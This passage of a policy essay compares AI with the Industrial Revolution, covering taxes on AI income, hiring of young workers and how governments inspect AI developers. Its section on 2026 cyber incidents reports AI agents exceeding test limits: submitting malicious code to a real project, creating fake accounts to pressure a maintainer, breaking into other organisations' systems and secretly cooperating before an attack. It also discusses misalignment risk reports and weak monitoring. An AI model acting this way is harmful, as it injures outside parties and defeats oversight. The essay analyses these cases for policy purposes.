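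Nayebi's model also assumes that the owners' share of income rises as AI improves, and this assumption matters even more. Tasks in the model are hard to substitute for one another, so work that only people can do should become more valuable as machines improve, as the builder's did. If better AI acted like more machines, the owners' share would therefore fall, and workers would gain through their pay. Nayebi chose a formula that makes the owners' share rise because he thought the usual one would make AI's capability look less important. His model therefore describes how to fund payments if AI income comes to dominate the economy, but it cannot show that this will happen.

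A government can also take its share through ownership. Norway invests its oil revenue in a public fund, and Singapore's government may spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on the reserves managed by its state investors. Competition between AI companies shrinks the profits that a government could tax. Some of the gain would then reach customers as lower prices, which would help people with little income much less than a payment would.

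### A tax on tokens

AI companies can avoid tax on their profits by moving software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose taxing tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and generate and companies bill for. If a customer in Greece bought $1 of tokens at a 10% tax rate, the company would owe Greece 10 cents, wherever its computers were.

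The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens sold. If they could not verify it, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues present the tax as enforceable but concede that reliable outside checks and standard rates are still unsolved. A provider can hide the tokens a model uses in its reasoning, and when a firm runs an open model on its own computers, there is no bill to check. Like the Factory Acts, the tax would depend on enforcement capacity, meaning the inspectors, records and penalties that make a law effective.

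The proposed token tax would also fail to remove an incentive to automate that Irwin and colleagues criticize. They argue that governments encourage employers to automate by taxing workers more heavily than the software that replaces them. But they would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax, and the incentive would remain. An ordinary sales tax would collect money from many of the insurer's customers without anyone having to count tokens.

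Irwin and colleagues accept that a badly designed tax could slow innovation or drive companies abroad, and suggest exempting small firms and waiting until AI profits are very large. However, they also argue that governments should act before they lose the incentive to, so waiting is politically risky. Other countries could also retaliate. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenues of its digital companies, so Irwin and colleagues think a group such as the European Union would have a better chance of success than a small country acting alone.

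### Countries without AI companies

Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to citizens of high-income democracies. A country that buys its AI from abroad may lose wages without gaining profits to tax. Nayebi argues that for such countries the headline tax rate matters less than whether they can stop companies from recording profits elsewhere. These countries would need rules that tax payments as they leave, and auditors who can trace them.

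Lower prices could still help people in other countries without any such policy. In the early nineteenth century, foreign customers received much of the benefit of cheaper British cotton, and cheap AI medical advice or tutoring could help people in poor countries in the same way. But lower prices help only if people still have an income. In Vietnam, child labour fell in the 1990s as families earned more from what they grew and sold. If robots elsewhere could make a poor country's exports more cheaply, its families would lose that income, and its government would have little revenue to replace it.

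### If people keep their jobs

These problems may not arise in the next few decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and human work to shift increasingly toward directing and checking AI systems. If they are right, people would still earn their living from work, and governments would have time to adapt.

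Evidence from France fits part of this. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, carried out from February to April 2026. About two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but mainly in support functions. Only 31% of those using it had seen productivity gains. Firms evidently adopted the technology much faster than they reorganised work around it. They expected larger gains within three years, along with moderate job losses.

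A slow transition can still be unfair. The power loom took decades to replace the handloom, yet handloom weavers lost most of their income. People may also have less time to adjust to AI than the comparison with electricity suggests, because AI systems can now do much of the work of writing software and may help speed up their own adoption.

### Young workers in 2026

The effects visible so far are mostly on young people looking for their first jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if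 it had grown as fast as in the others. The study found no comparable gap among older workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to help with tasks. Similarly, machines in the 1790s replaced spinners but assisted weavers.

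The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI, while firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as others. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

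Suppose an occupation exposed to AI used to hire 100 young people a year while 100 left. It now hires 72 while 77 leave. The number employed falls by only five a year, but 28 fewer newcomers get a job, so most of the damage would not show up in total employment.

AI may not be the main cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, once they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Something else might have been hurting graduates, or AI might be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 in the payroll records.

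There are also reasons to suspect AI. Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, but that boom had reversed by late 2022, and the gap has kept widening since, even after interest rates stopped rising. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain. The evidence on total employment is mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study that linked AI exposure to rising employment at the sector level up to 2024, and Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturers and service firms with heavier AI use expected to hire more.

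### Pay, prices and profits

When AI makes a firm more productive, the gain can go to workers as pay, to customers as lower prices, or to owners and suppliers as profit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and employers are often slow to change salaries.

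*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research showing that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators lost both work and earnings, even those with strong records. Like handloom weavers paid by the piece, they had no fixed salary, so their income fell at once.

Customers have not gained much yet either. According to Genre and Parpais, the French firms in the survey did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the firms' productivity rises as they expect while prices stay the same, the gain will go to pay or profit, including the profits of the companies that sell them AI.

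Those gains can be real without being widely shared. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI, with the least experienced improving most. The firm could have used the gain to raise pay, shorten hours or employ fewer people. Another study he cites found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, but that the gains were concentrated in larger firms. This is only indirect evidence about profits, because market value partly reflects what investors hope to earn later.

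The young people whom firms are not hiring are also unlikely to benefit much from shares or existing welfare programmes. Most have had little time to save money to invest. In the United States and France, unemployment benefit normally depends on having worked, so graduates who have not found a first job usually do not qualify.

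## How much must AI policy do beyond enabling the technology?

Taxes and payments can change who receives the income from AI, but they do not stop an AI agent from breaking into someone's computer, so governments also have to decide how far to control the technology itself. Some people want governments mainly to remove obstacles to AI. Some want rules against particular harms once someone has demonstrated them, and others want strong public institutions in place before the harms occur. Each group interprets the Industrial Revolution differently.

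### Clearing the way

Supporters of clearing the way for technology can point out that British pay kept up with output for about thirty years before most workers had a secure union or a vote, and that most Portuguese children had left work before inspectors visited factories in large numbers. ITIF still wants governments to act. It favours a "national developmentalism" in which the state supports companies and embraces new technology, and it calls policies hostile to either "a dead end for growth and innovation".

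The best argument for this view is that harm to people who never receive a useful technology is easy to overlook. A patient harmed by a faulty AI diagnosis may sue or attract news coverage, but if a patient dies because a regulator held up a good diagnostic tool, probably no record will link the death to the delay. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses".

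Rules written early can also be poorly suited to later versions of a technology. In 1865 Parliament, thinking of heavy steam engines on country roads, limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The speed limit still applied when light motor cars arrived in the 1890s, and Parliament did not exempt them until 1896.

History supports this view much better for wages than for smoke and sewage. Competition between mills made cloth cheaper for customers, but it gave no mill a reason to burn cleaner fuel. ITIF also attributes the wish to slow AI down to "neo-Luddite, anti-corporate activists", a description that is now out of date. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with AI agents.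 Some industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify a slower pace.

### Waiting for proof

Parliament mostly legislated one harm at a time, starting with pauper apprentices and reaching most trades outside textiles only in 1867. Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, recommend a similar approach to AI, with adaptable rules that address "demonstrable harms" and regulate results instead of methods. They warn that excessive regulation could protect the biggest companies from competition. The Factory Acts partly support this concern, since large mills could more easily pay for a school and a shift system than small ones could.

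A rule against a known harm can also define the offence precisely, as Parliament did in 1850 when it set the hours of the day in which women and young people could work. A law against selling medical chatbots that recommend dangerous doses would be much easier to apply than a law against "unsafe AI", which a court would have to define.

If regulators wait for proof of harm, people suffer the harm in the meantime. Children in small workshops waited 34 years longer than children in mills for a law to cover them. Proof also requires records, and often nobody keeps them until a law requires it. Much of what historians know about mill children after 1833 comes from the returns that inspectors collected.

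Kulothungan and colleagues cite two modern precedents. The first is the internet, which American policymakers regulated lightly in the 1990s. It grew very fast, but fraud and monopoly later led governments to intervene. The second is genetic engineering. Leading scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments in the 1970s, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety procedures. This is a precedent for acting early, because nobody had yet shown that the experiments hurt anyone.

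### Building institutions first

In Acemoglu and Johnson's history, workers gained only when power shifted, which supports building institutions early. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also argues that outcomes depend more on the institutions around a technology than on what it can do, and that schools, licensing and safety nets must adapt faster than they did in the nineteenth century.

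The best argument for doing more than enabling AI is that governments cannot set up an inspectorate quickly. Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802 and appointed paid inspectors 31 years later. Chesterman describes a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. Control is easy while a technology is new, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become costly. The regulated industry may also have become more powerful by then. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers counted in 2022.

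But an early institution may enforce the wrong requirements, as the first factory inspectors did when they had to demand attendance at schools that often did not exist. A new AI agency might test for dangers that never arrive, and the largest developers would probably have the most influence over its rules.

That objection is weaker against collecting information than against licensing products, because a useless record wastes an engineer's time, while a badly designed licence can keep a good product off the market. Governments could therefore start by inspecting developers and requiring them to keep records, well before they know which products to restrict. This would also give people who want to wait for proof the evidence they need.

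### Who can inspect an AI developer?

Some governments already have institutes that test AI. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 but gave it no legal power to demand access to a company's models. By August 2026, the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but was not releasing it to the public, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the US government is checking for the right things.

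Companies also assess themselves. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

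METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its opinion of that section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. Limited capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

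Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or legislator who read only the public report would have formed too favourable an opinion of that monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The terms have since improved in one respect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

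Fuller access produced evidence that the public could not see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. But METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much is missing.

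Details missing from a public report can change the impression a reader gets. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and described a speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

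METR does find mistakes. In reviewing an earlier risk report, from February, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It again accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence about what the model could do, but again judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Horner's career suggests that social ties matter less than legal powers. He stayed with mill owners and still prosecuted them, because Parliament had given him the right to enter their mills and take them to court.

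METR has neither right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike a bank, though, an AI company can make its evaluators leave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because all four agreed to take part.

| Inspector | Who grants access | What the inspector checks | What can follow |
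|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectors, from 1844 | Parliament | Ages, hours, schooling, fencing | Prosecution and a fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly the companies | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | A published report |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | The company's claims about risk | A published review, after redactions |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Legal duties of model developers | Fines, or withdrawal of a model |

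Legal powers would not solve every problem. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Inspectors in 1833 struggled to prove that a child was under nine, but the age limit itself was clear, and AI inspectors do not yet have a similarly clear standard.

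### Cyberattacks on outsiders

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected people and organisations outside the test in nine of 43 runs. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted and no longer allows internet access as standard. Because the institute is a government body, the incident shows that government inspection can itself put outsiders at risk.

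Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were told that they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. These records are better than any Horner had, but the company owns them, and it used Claude to read the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged.

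OpenAI had a similar problem. In July its internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hiscott and colleagues report that the agents had been secretly cooperating beforehand.

Greater wealth alone would not remove this kind of harm. Suppose a developer could isolate its test computers for $2 million a year. Without isolation, an agent has a 5% chance each year of doing $100 million of damage to other companies, or $5 million a year on average. Lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer a fifth of that, or $1 million. It therefore saves money by leaving the computers connected, and that would be true even if it were ten times as rich.

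Child labour was different because many parents wanted to keep their children out of work and did so once they could afford to. A richer developer has no such reason to protect strangers unless it cares about them or fears for its reputation. Anthropic evidently had such a reason, since it notified the affected organisations and widened its search without a court order. As potential victims get richer, they can also buy better defences, and AI can help them find weaknesses before attackers do. But many companies rely on the same free software, often maintained by volunteers, and each would prefer that the others pay to secure it.

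The law could instead make the developer pay the full $5 million, as workers' compensation made mill owners pay for injuries. Isolating the computers would then save it $3 million a year. This works only if someone can trace the damage to the developer and the developer can afford to pay. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose only $20 billion, so it would still take too much risk. And if a criminal downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer has no records of what the model did.

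### When a mistake cannot be undone

The comparison with factories is weakest for harms that happen quickly or cannot be reversed. Long hours and crushed fingers were visible and happened week after week. When the law of 1802 failed, children suffered, but Parliament could try again in 1819, 1833 and 1844. Makrehchi compares AI to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work and to nuclear technology in its risks, because some failures could be catastrophic and permanent. AI also spreads more easily than nuclear technology, because once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

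In an invented example, a medical AI would save 2,000 lives a year, so delaying it for two years of testing would lose 4,000 lives. There is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 people a month. If doctors would notice the flaw and withdraw the AI within two months, skipping the tests would cause 200 expected deaths, far fewer than the delay would. If the flaw would instead kill 100,000 people before anyone could stop it, skipping the tests would cause 10,000 expected deaths. Tests that always found the flaw would then save 6,000 more lives than the delay would lose. But if the tests found it only one time in three, they would save about 3,300 lives, fewer than the 4,000 lost to the delay.

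The argument for clearing the way is therefore strong when mistakes are easy to reverse, as with most office software. The argument for early control is stronger for biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, but only if the tests work. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that current methods would detect a higher risk, so the third case in the example may be closest to the present. That is a reason to improve the tests as well as require them.

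Inspectors would also have to work much faster than they did in Lancashire. METR's October review appeared 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered. If AI has roughly doubled the speed of research, researchers made about as much progress in those 14 weeks as they used to make in six months.

Makrehchi is more hopeful, because every past transition that looked uncontrollable, from printing to nuclear weapons, eventually came under some kind of control. But control can take several generations, as it did for children working in mills, and people can only look back on the catastrophes they survived. The contrast between AI and factories is also easy to exaggerate, because cotton dust and infected water did their damage unseen, while the institute and the companies detected most of the 2026 cyber incidents within months and changed their procedures.

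To test whether existing kinds of regulation can cope, Makrehchi suggests checking if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm or if harm grows faster than oversight. The incidents of 2026 were small enough to correct, which is encouraging but gives little evidence about a much more capable model.

### The law in late 2026

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Chesterman cites, describes three approaches to regulating digital technology, led by the market in the United States, by rights in the European Union and by the state in China. The EU has gone furthest towards a general law. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to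 assess serious risks and report incidents. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

China began with narrower rules for particular services. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. These rules protect the government's control over information at least as much as they protect outsiders from harm. They also show that a government can inspect AI companies closely without making the inspectors independent of politics.

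In the United States, the states acted first. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the most capable models. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a national bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to submit to licensed outside evaluators and would override such state laws. Companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Like the 1802 law, a pledge provides no official to check compliance.

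In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. None of the known incidents of 2026 seems to have come near that threshold.

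Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is in tension with Anthropic's statement, made the day before the leak, that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. An evaluator with one large client depends on that client's money even if no single fee depends on the results.

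Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Parliament handled a similar problem with age certificates by restricting who could sign them.

To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports a critic's complaint that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since a government could block a model to punish a company it dislikes, and Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect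 itself from that. But a judge who must decide without deferring to the specialists may take longer than an imminent risk allows.

Hashim prefers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research to the FRONTIER Act's. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that passing the draft would clearly be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic described the draft as a set of sensible policies, but after the criticism its head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

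The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Parliament had to revise its factory laws four times between 1844 and 1853, partly to keep up with owners who evaded them.
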